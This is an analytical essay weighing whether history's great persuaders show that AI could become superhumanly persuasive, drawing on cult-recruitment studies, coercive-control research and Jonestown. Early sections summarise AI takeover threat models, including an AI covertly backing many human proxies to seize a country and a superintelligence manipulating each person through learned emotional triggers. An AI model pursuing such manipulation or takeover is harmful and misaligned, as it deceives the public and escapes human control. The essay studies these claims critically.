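# Exceptional human persuaders as evidence for superhuman persuasion by AI

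## What is the argument from exceptional human persuaders?

The argument from exceptional human persuaders uses the most persuasive people as evidence of how persuasive artificial intelligence could become. Its proponents point to cult leaders, demagogues, con artists and founders of religions who seem to have talked others into giving up their money, their families or their lives. They infer that such persuasive power is possible, and that a sufficiently capable AI could have it too, probably to a greater degree. This is a kind of existence proof, an argument that something is possible because somebody has observed a case of it. The argument comes up mostly in debates over the risks of advanced AI, because a system that could talk people into things would not need a body or a weapon to achieve its goals.

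Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a version of the argument in reply to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, but doubted that anything could create a "super-cult" that attracts even people who would normally never join a cult. Alexander first answered that anyone who thinks persuasion stops at the best persuader on record has the burden of proof. Socrates, he wrote, might have supposed that nothing gets colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, since Athens rarely did, but the real limit is far lower, and it took experiment and theory to find it. Alexander allowed that the best persuader on record might happen to be at the limit, but he saw no evidence for it.

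Alexander then argues that Hubbard seems to mark the upper limit for cult leaders only because people stop using the phrase for anyone more successful. He ranks Hitler above Hubbard. Hitler had no wealth or standing when he joined a party of fifty-five members, and by Alexander's reckoning he ruled Germany about ten years later (in fact a little over thirteen). Alexander ranks Muhammad higher still, because he began with his own family and friends, lost his home city, won over another and came back at the head of an army. Alexander says he is calling Muhammad a genius at creating movements, not evil or manipulative. He concludes that the level of ability to worry about is the one above Muhammad's.

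Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, starts with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, since their existence shows that this level of skill is possible. He then imagines that it can also read every signal the listener gives off, think for as long as it likes, draw on a vast store of knowledge, rehearse the conversation against simulated people before choosing each line, and avoid every stupid or emotional move. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026) described a lower bar in *The Three AI Pills*. Given tools like those a human would have, the AI need only do considerably better than any human, and combining the skills of many different people and processing more information faster would be enough. If it needs a human presence or a particular social setting, it can arrange one, at worst by telling a person with an earpiece what to say.

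A commenter on *The Three AI Pills* argues that no single salesman, politician or cult leader works on most people, but most people are susceptible to someone. The commenter concludes that a system with the "convex hull" of human persuasive ability can win most people over by ordinary talk. The argument strictly requires a system that picks, for each listener, the style that works on that listener. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points, so a point inside it represents a blend of the persuaders at the corners, and a blend of a preacher and a car salesman might work on nobody.

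The gain from such a switch would depend on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10% of the public. If they appeal to entirely separate people, a system with all ten styles can reach everyone. If being won over by one persuader is unrelated to being won over by another, it can reach about 65%. If the same easily led tenth of the public falls for all ten, it can reach only 10%, no more than a single persuader. All three figures assume that the system can tell which style a listener needs, or can try several without putting the listener off.

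*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on whether an AI could take over a country, contains the bluntest version of the argument. In debates, its writer would name powerful historical figures and add, "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system better than humans at nearly everything.) The AI in that essay picks ambitious humans and helps them rise, so it does not have to charm a nation itself. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead imagines a superintelligence spread across the internet that nudges each person with the emotional triggers it has learned for that person.

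Put as explicit steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some humans have had extreme persuasive power.
2. They had it because of their own abilities, such as reading people and choosing words, and not mainly because of their circumstances.
3. An AI could acquire each of those abilities, and could combine abilities that no single human has had together.
4. It would add advantages that no human has, such as speed and the capacity to hold millions of conversations at once.
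5. Nobody has given a good reason to think that the best human persuader stands at or near the limit of what is possible.
6. Therefore an AI could be more persuasive than any human who has ever lived.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2, which people who use the argument often leave unstated. Alexander does defend it, granting that Hitler drew on existing racism and discontent but replying that both have existed everywhere forever, while there has been only one Hitler. But a rare outcome can come from rare circumstances as easily as from rare talent, and *Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay that grades persuasive power from "subhuman" upwards, treats the success of most charismatic leaders as highly situational. If premise 2 is false, part of the argument survives, because Mowshowitz allows his AI to arrange its own circumstances. But the conclusion then depends on what the AI can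 arrange, and the great persuaders are no longer proof of what talk alone can do.

### Persuasion, coercion and three meanings of "superhuman"

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Coercion means making someone comply by threatening them, using force or removing their alternatives.

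Participants in the debate often use these terms more loosely. Another commenter on *The Three AI Pills* thought for a year and a half that "super persuasion" made no sense, until a friend explained that it included blackmail, bribery, deception, hypnotism and drugs. On the definitions above, deception is manipulation and blackmail is coercion. Drugging someone is not communication, and a bribe is a purchase, whose effect depends on how much the briber can pay. Nobody doubts that threatening someone with a gun changes their behaviour, so if threats count as persuasion, premise 1 is trivially true and is no evidence of how powerful talk is.

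The word "superhuman" is just as unclear. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says superhuman persuasion is loosely defined and different for different people, and predicts that any strict benchmark for it would soon stop measuring anything. Still, a good part of the disagreement arises because people use the word in at least three different senses.

A *higher average effect* means that the AI moves the typical listener further than the best humans would. Experimenters can measure this, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result from nearly 19,000 conversations.

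*Greater reach* means that the AI is no better than the best human at persuading any one person, but persuades far more people. *Levels of superpersuasion* describes this as a charismatic leader made "super-numerous" or "super-personalised", and says that anything stronger would be surprising.

*Near-universal success* means getting almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. The same essay quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. He may well be right, but his remark counts only against near-universal success. Someone could agree with it and still expect AI to have both a higher average effect and greater reach. Mowshowitz complains about sceptics who treat an AI as unpersuasive unless it can win over everybody, cold, in one attempt and with text alone.

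The same average effect can also come from very different patterns of persuasion. If 100 listeners rate their agreement from 0 to 100, a speaker who moves each of them by 5 points has an average effect of 5 points. So does a speaker who moves five of them from 0 to 100 and leaves the other ninety-five unmoved. Hubbard's career fits the second pattern, since he inspired devotion in a few people and met indifference or ridicule from nearly everyone else. The devotion of those few proves that total devotion is possible, but not that anyone could have persuaded the rest, and nostalgebraist's doubt was about the rest.

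### Levers, and a formula for followers

A lever is a source of influence that one can separate from the persuader's skill with words. The main ones are these:

- **Screening:** sorting people so that effort goes only to those likely to comply.
- **Reach:** access to a large audience, through broadcasts, posters or a staff of recruiters.
- **Time:** the hours, or years, that the persuader can spend on one person.
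- **Isolation:** separating a person from friends, family and outside information.
- **Social proof:** people's tendency to take the behaviour of others as evidence of what is true or right, which a room full of believers sets to work on a newcomer.
- **Exit cost:** what a person would lose by leaving a group or relationship.

In *What makes something a cult?*, an analysis for Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that people judging how cult-like a group is attend mainly to control, isolation and the suppression of outside information, and less to strange practices or predictions. Discouraging members from consulting outside sources was the clearest single predictor of a high rating. These ratings show what people think a cult is and can't establish which methods work on members. But the raters were responding to things a group does to its members, and a leader with no gift for words could order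 most of them.

Rasputin, the faith healer who gained influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, appears on lists of history's great persuaders, but his case shows how hard it is for outsiders to see what gives a persuader influence. *Levels of superpersuasion* attributes much of his influence to the couple's vulnerability, because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son and the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. Rasputin did not have to create these vulnerabilities. Others at court were less impressed by him, and some of them murdered him.

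A simple formula helps to keep the contributions apart:

followers = people reached × share who engage × share who convert × share who stay

A persuader's following is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who go on to a serious conversation, the share of those who convert, and the share of converts who stay. Screening determines who goes on to the serious conversation, time and social proof raise the share who convert, and isolation and the difficulty of leaving keep up the share who stay. Skill with words mostly affects how many people go on to that conversation and how many convert, but historical records tend to give only the total following. A persuader who wins and keeps one in every thousand people reached will have 10 followers after reaching 10,000 people, and 50,000 after reaching 50 million by radio, with no change in skill. Alexander's ladder ranks persuaders by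 total following, so part of the gap between its rungs comes from reach. For religions, part also comes from children born to believers, military conquest and adoption by states, to which *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* attributes most religious growth.

Impressions can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Persuader A reaches 10,000 people, screens out all but the 20 who look most promising, and wins over 10 of them. Persuader B also reaches 10,000 people, speaks to all of them, and wins over 100. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone who converts stays.

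| | Persuader A | Persuader B |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who engage | 0.2% (20 people) | 100% |
| Share of those who convert | 50% | 1% |
| Share who stay | 100% | 100% |
| Followers | 10 | 100 |
| Yield | 0.1% | 1% |

A's yield, the share of people approached who end up doing what the persuader wants, is a tenth of B's. Yet A looks fifty times stronger to someone who visits their meetings, because A wins over half the people in the room and B wins over one in a hundred. Even A's ten converts, from a meeting of twenty, may overstate what A's words achieved. If eight of the twenty would have joined whoever had spoken to them, A's talk accounts for only two.

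It makes sense for A to screen people if time is short, because twenty conversations take far less time than ten thousand. But A's meeting is poor evidence of how well A could persuade a stranger picked at random, and a super-cult would have to win over a great many such strangers.

### Counting only the successes

In addition to screening within each persuader's audience, survivorship across persuaders distorts the evidence. People remember the founders who succeeded and hear little of those who failed, so they judge the power of founders in general from the successes.

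Chance alone can produce a very large following. Suppose 1,024 equally skilled founders each start a group with 10 followers, and every year each group either doubles or collapses, with even odds. After ten years one group, on average, will be left, with 10,240 followers. Anyone looking back at its founder's career would find it hard to believe that ten straight successes were due to luck alone, as they were in this example. Real founders surely differ in skill, but we cannot tell how much from the size of the largest following alone.

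*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to the objection that dictators who rose through persuasion were just lucky. It argues that conscious, large-scale political scheming is rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, and that Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. It concludes that they were doing something that worked. This inference is fair but weaker than it looks. Suppose that one person in a hundred has the trait, and that it raises the chance of becoming a dictator from one in a billion to one in a million. Then about nine in ten dictators will have the trait, but all except one in a million of the people who have it will still fail, even though it makes them a thousand times more likely to succeed. Estimating how much power the trait confers therefore requires counting the schemers who failed.

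The same mistake can make people underrate ability. A commenter on *The Three AI Pills* cites baseball fans who call professional pitchers bad hitters. Most of those pitchers would be the best hitter in an amateur league. They look poor only beside other players who reached the major leagues by being extremely good at something. A list of famous leaders is also a selected group, so comparing them with each other is a bad guide to how any of them would have done with an ordinary audience in an ordinary year.

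*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that most people with dictatorial ambitions fail, so it proposes that the AI back many human proxies at once and give more support to those who make progress. Such a plan might succeed with proxies no more gifted than the would-be dictators of the past. Its success would come from greater reach and would involve many failed attempts, but the successful proxy would look like a genius to anyone who had not seen the others.

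## How many people do cults win over, and who joins?

Researchers did count the people who said no to one well-known group, the Unification Church, whose members newspapers called Moonies. It began in Korea in the 1950s under Sun Myung Moon. It is a high-demand group, meaning that it claims authority over most of its members' lives. Its full-time members in the West mostly lived together and spent their days raising money and recruiting. Recruiters invited people to a residential workshop, usually a weekend, and then pressed the willing ones to stay for more. A researcher could therefore count the guests and see what became of them, which nobody could do for everyone who heard Hitler speak.

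### Counting the guests

The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reported that 90% of the people who attended a Unification Church workshop did not join, and that most of those who did join left within two years. Her research was unusually thorough. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists questionnaires that Barker collected in 1978 and 1979 from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops in the London area and 1,621 who applied to attend one. She also attended workshops and compared members with a control group with no connection to the church.

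The usual figures are for about 1,000 people who attended a workshop in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were members two years later. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, instead reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members after two years. Barker's own summary is consistent with both versions.

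Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed guests through a 21-day sequence of the church's workshops for *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980). Of every 100 guests, 71 left after the first two days and 9 eventually joined, which is close to Barker's rate. But someone who first attended on day three, like the visitor to Persuader A's meetings, would have seen 9 of the remaining 29 guests join, almost a third.

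Both counts cover only people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with strangers. Neither includes the number who walked past the recruiter in the street. If one person in a hundred accepted the invitation (an invented figure), the church would have gained about 4 people over two years for every 10,000 it approached.

The totals were small too. Barker writes that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, though 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s. It was one of the most visible groups of its kind. She thinks there could have been 1,000 or more new movements since the Second World War, and that many of them never had a hundred followers at once. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996) estimates that at least about 1% of people are involved in such a group at some point in their lives.

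### What the workshops did to people

According to Sexton's account of Barker's findings, members never left guests alone and flattered them constantly. In Liverpool somebody told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Guests had no time to reflect, and recruiters managed the discussion so that guests had little chance to compare doubts. When a journalist for The Spectator (1981) spent time with British members, they put a young Finnish woman in charge of him.

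Recruiters also hid who they were. Sexton reports that 18% of American members admitted they had realised only after joining that the group was Moon's church. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit named Chris who spent weeks at a farm in Boonville, California, and signed a pledge to stay longer without being told that the Unification Church ran it. Hiding the church's involvement is manipulation, but it requires discipline more than eloquence.

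Most of the other techniques need no special talent either. Ordinary members did this work, and Moon did not have to be present. The guests had never met him, and some did not know he was involved, so his Western following does not by itself prove that he was personally persuasive.

The workshops also suggest that these techniques have limited power. Recruiters used company, flattery, social proof and concealment together on people who had volunteered to come, and about nine in ten still didn't join.

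### Who joined

Barker did not find that members were unusually weak or disturbed. In the West about two-thirds were men, most were in their twenties, and most were middle class. Sexton reports that they tended to come from happy families and that nothing clearly marked them as especially suggestible. Many had gone through a low point in happiness and confidence somewhat later in life than is normal. Barker also asked members, guests who had nearly joined and outsiders what their ideal in life had been when they met the church. The answer that best distinguished members from the other two groups was that their ideal had been "something", though they did not know what.

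The best-known account of how such a person becomes a member is Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). The two sociologists watched the church's first American group from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had 21 converts, and had full information on 15 of them. They set out seven conditions for conversion and compared them to a funnel, because each one reduces the number of people still available.

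1. **Tension.** The person has felt some acute frustration for a long time. Elmer, a factory worker, thought of himself as an intellectual and inventor but had failed at college twice.
2. **A religious outlook on problems.** The person explains troubles in religious terms, and not in psychiatric or political ones. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, and never decided which explanation to accept.
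3. **Seeking.** Ordinary churches have disappointed the person, who has begun to look for something else.
4. **A turning point.** The person meets the group soon after a move, a business failure, the end of a course or some other upheaval.
5. **A bond with a member.** Affection comes before belief. Lester, a graduate student, turned his life over to the group's leader weeks before he could reconcile her doctrine with his own reasoning.
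6. **Weak ties outside.** Friends and relatives are absent, distant or unaware of what is going on. A newly married student who was half convinced gave the group up in tears for his wife, although he still thought its message was probably true.
7. **Intensive interaction.** Daily contact turns someone who merely professes belief into a full-time worker. Five early believers made this change only when the leader moved into a house that some of them shared, a few dozen yards from the others.

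A recruiter can't change a stranger's past frustrations, religious outlook, searching or recent upheavals, but can look for people who already have them. The group screened for such people by choosing where to recruit. Its main method was to send members to religious gatherings, where they pretended to be seekers themselves. Skill could matter more in forming a bond, and perhaps in keeping a wavering person close, but even then a recruiter was competing with any friends and family the person already had.

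Lofland and Stark built their model from the same few converts it explains. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared the model with case studies of ten religious groups, including the one Lofland and Stark studied, and found weak support for most of its conditions. Converts tend to report tension before they joined. But in one study of Catholic Pentecostals, a matched sample of people outside the movement reported about as much, and people who believe a new faith has saved them have a reason to remember their old lives as miserable. Weak outside ties mattered in six of the ten groups, mostly ones that the public looked down on and that demanded a break with ordinary life. Bonds with members mattered in eight, and intensive interaction was the most consistent condition. Greil and Rudy concluded that only these last two conditions seemed indispensable.

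Galanter's study partly avoids the memory problem because he took measurements while people were still going through the workshops. Greil and Rudy report that his participants scored lower on a scale of well-being than a matched group of non-members, which supports the idea of tension after all. Guests who joined had a stronger need for company than guests who did not. Those who considered membership and turned it down had more ties outside the church. So although they went through the same workshops, joiners and leavers differed partly in their lives outside the church, which recruiters had not arranged.

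### Friends before strangers

Young Oon Kim, a former professor from Korea whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, led that first American group. The sociologist Sean Everton (2013) recounts in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* that she began by speaking at public events and won no converts. Her first three converts were friends she made after she became a lodger with one of them, and their husbands joined next. If she had persuaded people mainly through what she said, her public talks should have won at least one convert.

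Stark later found the same pattern with far better numbers. He and William Sims Bainbridge, in *Networks of Faith* (1980), used the records of all Mormon missionaries in Washington State for 1976–77. Everton gives the share of contacts that led to a conversion, sorted by the part that a Mormon friend or relative had played:

| How the missionaries reached the person | Share who converted |
|---|---|
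| Door-to-door call, no friend or relative involved | 0.1% |
| Referral, without naming the Mormon who suggested it | 7% |
| Referral, naming the Mormon who suggested it | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | about 50% |

The success rate in the last row, for meetings in a friend's home, is about 500 times the rate in the first. The missionaries' eloquence does not explain a gap this large. Most of them in the 1990s were under twenty-one (Stark 1998, *The Basis of Mormon Success*), and they served for only two years.

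The 500-fold difference in conversion rates also doesn't isolate the effect of a friend's presence. Stark points out that missionaries often arrive after friends or relatives have already brought someone to a serious level of interest. Members had been persuading and screening people for months or years. A Mormon magazine told its readers to form close friendships with non-Mormons first and to play down or avoid religion while they did so. The 50% leaves out the uncounted friendships that never led to an invitation. Friends also tend to resemble each other, so a member's friends may have been more likely than strangers to join anyway.

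Still, recruitment through social ties turns up again and again, and Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, calls it about as close to a law as the social sciences have. The standard exception is the Hare Krishna movement, which required members to cut their ties with outsiders, so they had to recruit in public places. Stark, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, says that groups that recruit lonely people grow slowly because those converts bring few others with them. A group that picks isolated people, or isolates its members after they join, may therefore keep them more easily but will run short of new ones.

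### Is 4% low or high?

Barker concluded from her figures that mind control could hardly explain membership adequately. The church failed to recruit nine in ten guests and then lost most of the rest, so people can plainly resist its methods. Sexton adds that the church had only about 2,000 full-time members in America by 1984, and suggests that with enough effort, someone might recruit 2,000 Americans to almost anything.

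Psychologists who defend the idea of mind control think the same figures are remarkable. The guests came for one short programme, and two years later almost 4% of them were full-time members. At the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, by these psychologists' account, only about 1% of the audience answered the call to come forward, and those people then went back to their families and jobs. They add that no responsible defender of the idea ever claimed mind control works on everyone. A technique can be effective even if it fails on many people, just as a painkiller can be effective even if it does nothing for some patients.

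They are right that a low yield does not rule out a strong effect on a few people. Barker's figures count against near-universal success, but a defender of mind control can concede that without weakening the case much. But the comparison with Graham does not show that the church's recruiters were better persuaders. Graham spoke to a stadium for an evening, whereas a workshop guest had agreed to spend a weekend with the group and had somebody's attention throughout. If each guest had one companion for 30 waking hours, then at a yield of 4% the church spent 750 hours of companionship for every member who lasted two years, or more than four months of full-time work. The critics could fairly answer that the church was asking for far more than a walk to the front of a stadium. The two rates differ in audience, effort and size of request, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other.

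A useful baseline would be the number of guests who would have joined something similar without the workshop. Lofland and Stark thought that the group they watched had few if any advantages over other unusual religions in attracting people with the right background. It was there and able to make friends with them. If that holds for Barker's guests, many of the 4% would have joined some such group anyway, and the workshop mostly determined which one. The recruiters' success would then have come largely from screening, much of which the guests did themselves by turning up. If instead most of the 4% would have finished their degrees and taken ordinary jobs, the workshops changed the course of about one life in 25, which is a large effect for a programme that began with a weekend.

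Barker's and Galanter's counts cannot show whether the workshops had an effect, because everyone counted attended one. To find out, a researcher would have had to randomly assign willing applicants to a workshop or a waiting list and compare the two groups two years later. Even a large difference would reflect the combined influence of company, flattery, social proof and concealment. To isolate the recruiters' skill, the researcher would also have to assign similar guests to gifted and dull recruiters, which none of these studies did. The Mormon records come closest to holding the persuader fixed while the circumstances change, and in them success rates differed 500-fold between circumstances.

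## How do high-demand groups keep the people they have?

Most recruits to the Unification Church left within two years, but some stayed for decades. Some members who stay that long, hand over their savings and stop speaking to their parents may have stopped believing years ago but be unable to afford to leave. That possibility weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence that a leader can talk people into anything.

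### How control builds up

Groups usually begin with small requests. A newcomer gives up a weekend, then two evenings a week, then a holiday, and each request seems modest compared with the one before. Each sacrifice also gives the newcomer a reason to think well of the group, because people don't like to think they gave up something valuable, such as a good job, for nothing. An article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a honeymoon period, after which converts discover things they weren't told at the start. By then they may have a spouse and children in the group and have fallen out with their friends outside it.

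Former members described the later stages to two recent inquiries. *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (Dave, Stein and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 105 people from 36 groups. Half of these people were born or grew up in their group. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), the report of an Australian state inquiry, draws on 291 submissions, 317 anonymous questionnaires and eight days of hearings.

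Groups can separate members from family and friends by filling their time, without physically confining them. In the British survey, 71% of those who answered the question said their group had isolated them from friends, and 56% said it had isolated them from their parents. More than half had to justify any time they spent away from the group, and about a third had to submit time sheets.

Separation makes members dependent. Of the 77 British respondents who answered questions about money, 83% had done unpaid work for their group. Someone who works unpaid and lives in the group's housing has no savings and nowhere else to live. The Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* quotes one person who had so little education that only minimum-wage jobs were open outside the family business, which was especially hard after a divorce. Members can also depend on the group for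 affection. If all of a member's friends belong to the group, its leaders can end those friendships by telling the friends to cut contact.

Many groups also make members confess their doubts and report on each other. Leaders find out who is wavering this way, so doubters learn to keep quiet. If ten of the twenty people in a room have stopped believing but expect to be punished for admitting it, all twenty will profess their faith. Each of the ten will then think he or she is the only doubter, so social proof still works on them.

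Finally, groups punish doubt and departure, often by shunning, in which remaining members refuse all contact with the person. Of 103 British respondents, 75% had faced losing family or friends who stayed behind, 40 reported stalking or harassment after they left, and 26 reported threats. Shunning also affects members who never try to leave, because they have seen what it does to others.

These figures come from people who chose to respond, so they can't show how common such treatment is. Dave and colleagues wrote for the Family Survival Trust, a charity that campaigns for a law against coercive control in groups. In the Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, 94.9% of questionnaire respondents reported psychological harm and 52.4% physical harm. If a group had harmed 100 of its 1,000 former members, and half of those harmed but only 1% of the others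 filled in a questionnaire, 50 of the 59 responses, or 85%, would report harm, although the true rate would be 10%. Such figures can also understate harm, because people who are still inside and frightened are unlikely to answer. The testimony is much better evidence of which methods groups use and how one method supports another.

### Thought reform and coercive control

The best-known list of such methods comes from *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961). Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of political re-education that Western journalists called brainwashing. He proposed eight criteria for judging whether another environment resembles it.

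Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker (not the Stark who studied the Mormons), found a pattern in abusive relationships that he called coercive control. It consists of sustained isolation, surveillance, rules and punishment that remove a person's independence. *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) explains that British police had missed this pattern because they treated each assault as a separate, often minor, incident. The British government's definition of controlling behaviour covers isolating people from support, exploiting their resources, depriving them of the means to resist or escape, and regulating their everyday lives. Such conduct between partners or relatives has been a crime in England and Wales since December 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years.

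| Lifton's criterion | What it involves | Closest counterpart in coercive control |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controlling all communication, within the group and with outsiders | Isolation from friends and family |
| Mystical manipulation | Staging events that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose | None |
| Demand for purity | Dividing the world into good and evil, so that everyone falls short and feels guilty | Humiliation |
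| Cult of confession | Making people disclose everything, including invented crimes | Surveillance |
| Sacred science | Treating the doctrine as both holy and scientifically certain | None |
| Loading the language | Reducing hard questions to slogans that end discussion | None |
| Doctrine over person | Overruling what people have experienced for themselves | "Gaslighting", or making victims doubt their own perceptions |
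| Dispensing of existence | Deciding who has a right to exist | Threats, in part |

Stark treats money, housing and food as central, while Lifton's list includes little about them. Stark's account also applies without a doctrine, which is central to Lifton's. A violent husband rarely has what Lifton calls a "sacred science", and he may charm no one outside the house, yet he can control every hour of his wife's day. Extreme control over another person therefore doesn't prove extraordinary persuasive talent.

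Even in Lifton's account, control often makes people act like believers without making them believe. He thought milieu control was the most basic of his eight themes, but said it never becomes absolute. He also observed that compulsory confession leaves people with more secrets than before, many of them doubts about the movement. Some recite the slogans in public while privately disagreeing with them.

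Some scholars object to applying Stark's idea to religious groups at all. *"Cults," Coercion, and Control* (2023) accepts that the idea has things in common with older work on thought reform, but calls its use in the study of cults "largely superficial" and treats it as a way of reviving talk of brainwashing. Thompson and Doherty (2025) told the Victorian inquiry that people were stretching the concept too far. Their objection is good where members live in their own homes, keep their own wages and merely obey strict rules, but much weaker where the group owns the house and keeps the wages, because the group then has the same hold over a member that an abusive partner has.

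### The price of leaving

Benjamin Zablocki, an American sociologist, defended a narrower version of the idea of brainwashing. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) he treated it as one of several things that raise the cost of leaving a religious community, and rejected the claim that it explains everything cults do. Following another sociologist, Stephen Kent, he argued that groups use brainwashing to retain members, not to obtain them. *Methodological Fallacies in Anthony's Critique of Exit Cost Analysis* (2005) contrasts the Chinese authorities, who obtained prisoners by force and used brainwashing to retain them, with cults, which obtain people by charismatic appeal and only sometimes use brainwashing to retain them. If he is right, the nine in ten workshop guests who never joined the Unification Church are not evidence against brainwashing, because the church would not yet have tried it on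 them.

The reasoning is easy to write down. A member leaves when

value of life outside − value of life inside > exit cost

Suppose a member thinks life outside the group would be worth $20,000 more to her than life inside. If leaving would cost her the equivalent of $10,000, she goes. But if the group later becomes her landlord, her employer and her only source of friends, leaving might cost her the equivalent of $100,000, and she stays even though nobody has persuaded her of anything in the meantime.

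Zablocki proposed to measure exit cost by asking members how much money they would need to leave. If the answer is $10,000 one year and $100,000 the next, he would infer that the exit cost has risen. But the answer also depends on how much a member prefers life inside or outside the group. The trapped member in the example would lose $100,000 by leaving but values life outside at $20,000 more, so she would ask for $80,000. A contented member who would lose only $10,000 by leaving, but values life inside at $70,000 more, would ask for the same amount. A researcher would have to find out separately whether each member wants to leave. Exit costs also rise in ordinary marriages and careers, so a before-and-after measurement would need a comparison group.

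Dick Anthony, a psychologist and Zablocki's most persistent critic, objected that nobody had shown that high-demand groups lose fewer members than other new religions. Zablocki answered that a group can lose most of its recruits and still keep a very strong hold on a small core. That is true, but the core may be the people who were most devoted from the start.

Retention is easier to isolate among people born into a group, because nobody had to recruit them. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* reports interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with such former members. Many had put off leaving because it would mean a break with their parents, and many felt that they had more trouble finding work, dating and going to college after they left.

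Zablocki also expected leaders to consider whether brainwashing members would take less effort than the surveillance it would save. Convinced members need less watching, so a leader needs more guards when followers are losing conviction.

### Peoples Temple, from Indianapolis to Jonestown

Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the mid-1950s. At first he relied mainly on persuasion and manipulation, and members could leave almost as easily as they could leave any other church. He preached racial integration in a segregated city, and his church fed the poor and ran care homes. He also faked healings by passing off chicken offal as tumours that the sick had expelled.

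In 1965 Jones, who said he feared a nuclear war, moved to Redwood Valley in rural northern California with about a hundred followers. The move screened his followers, because only those willing to uproot themselves for him went. It also left them dependent on each other for company, because they knew nobody else there.

The Temple expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles in the early 1970s and gained thousands of members, many of them black and many elderly. It offered housing, medical help and a serious commitment to racial equality, so joining was often a sensible choice. The most committed members moved into communal houses and handed over their wages, pensions and property. They confessed in front of each other, watched beatings, and signed statements admitting to crimes they had not committed, which the Temple could use against them if they left. Jones once gave his inner circle wine,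 then told them it was poison to see how they would react.

Even so, people left. In California, members could catch a bus, turn to relatives or talk to reporters, and in 1977 former members told their stories to the magazine *New West*. As publication approached, Jones and hundreds of followers moved to Jonestown, a farming settlement that the Temple had begun building in the rainforest of Guyana three years earlier. Persuasion still mattered, because most adults went willingly, expecting a community free of racism.

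Once in Jonestown, members of the Peoples Temple could not easily leave or check what Jones told them. Georgetown, the capital, was about 150 miles away, and people reached it by boat or small plane. Temple staff took members' passports, read their letters and posted armed guards. Jones talked to them over loudspeakers for hours at a time. When he claimed that mercenaries were about to attack, nobody could telephone a friend or buy a newspaper to check.

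Jones also held rehearsals, called "white nights". Deborah Layton, a senior member who escaped in May 1978, described one in a sworn statement the following month. Everyone, including the children, lined up to drink a small glass of red liquid and was told they would die within 45 minutes. When the time was up, Jones told them there had been no poison and that he had been testing their loyalty. Such rehearsals let him identify anyone who would refuse, and led the rest to believe it was safe to drink.

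In November 1978 Leo Ryan, a United States congressman, arrived at Jonestown with journalists and worried relatives. About fifteen members asked to leave with him, and eleven others slipped away through the jungle on the morning of 18 November. Jones was still there and talking, but leaving had suddenly become easier for Ryan's group because Ryan had planes. Together, the two groups were a small part of a population of about a thousand. Among those who stayed, some had family who would not go, some did not trust Ryan, and some still believed.

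Temple gunmen then killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip. Jones gathered everyone in the central pavilion and told them that soldiers would come and torture their children. On a recording of the meeting, a member named Christine Miller argues that they could go to the Soviet Union instead of dying and that the babies deserve to live. Jones answers her, but other members shout her down. Adults poisoned the children first, and parents who had just watched their children die had little reason to resist.

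Armed guards stood around the pavilion at Jonestown. *The Connection Between Cults and Domestic Violence*, an article on abusive relationships, says that those who refused to drink the poison were reportedly injected. It puts the number who died this way at 918, including 304 children, but 918 is the total for the day, made up of 909 deaths at Jonestown, five at the airstrip and four in Georgetown. Nobody knows how many of the adults drank willingly, because survivors described both eagerness and force, and pathologists autopsied only a handful of the bodies.

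The deaths of the children at Jonestown are not evidence of Jones's persuasive power, since the children had no choice. Some adults probably were persuaded to kill and die, after years of sermons, confession and rehearsal. But Jones never got followers to do anything comparable while they could still go home after the service.

### The dispute over brainwashing

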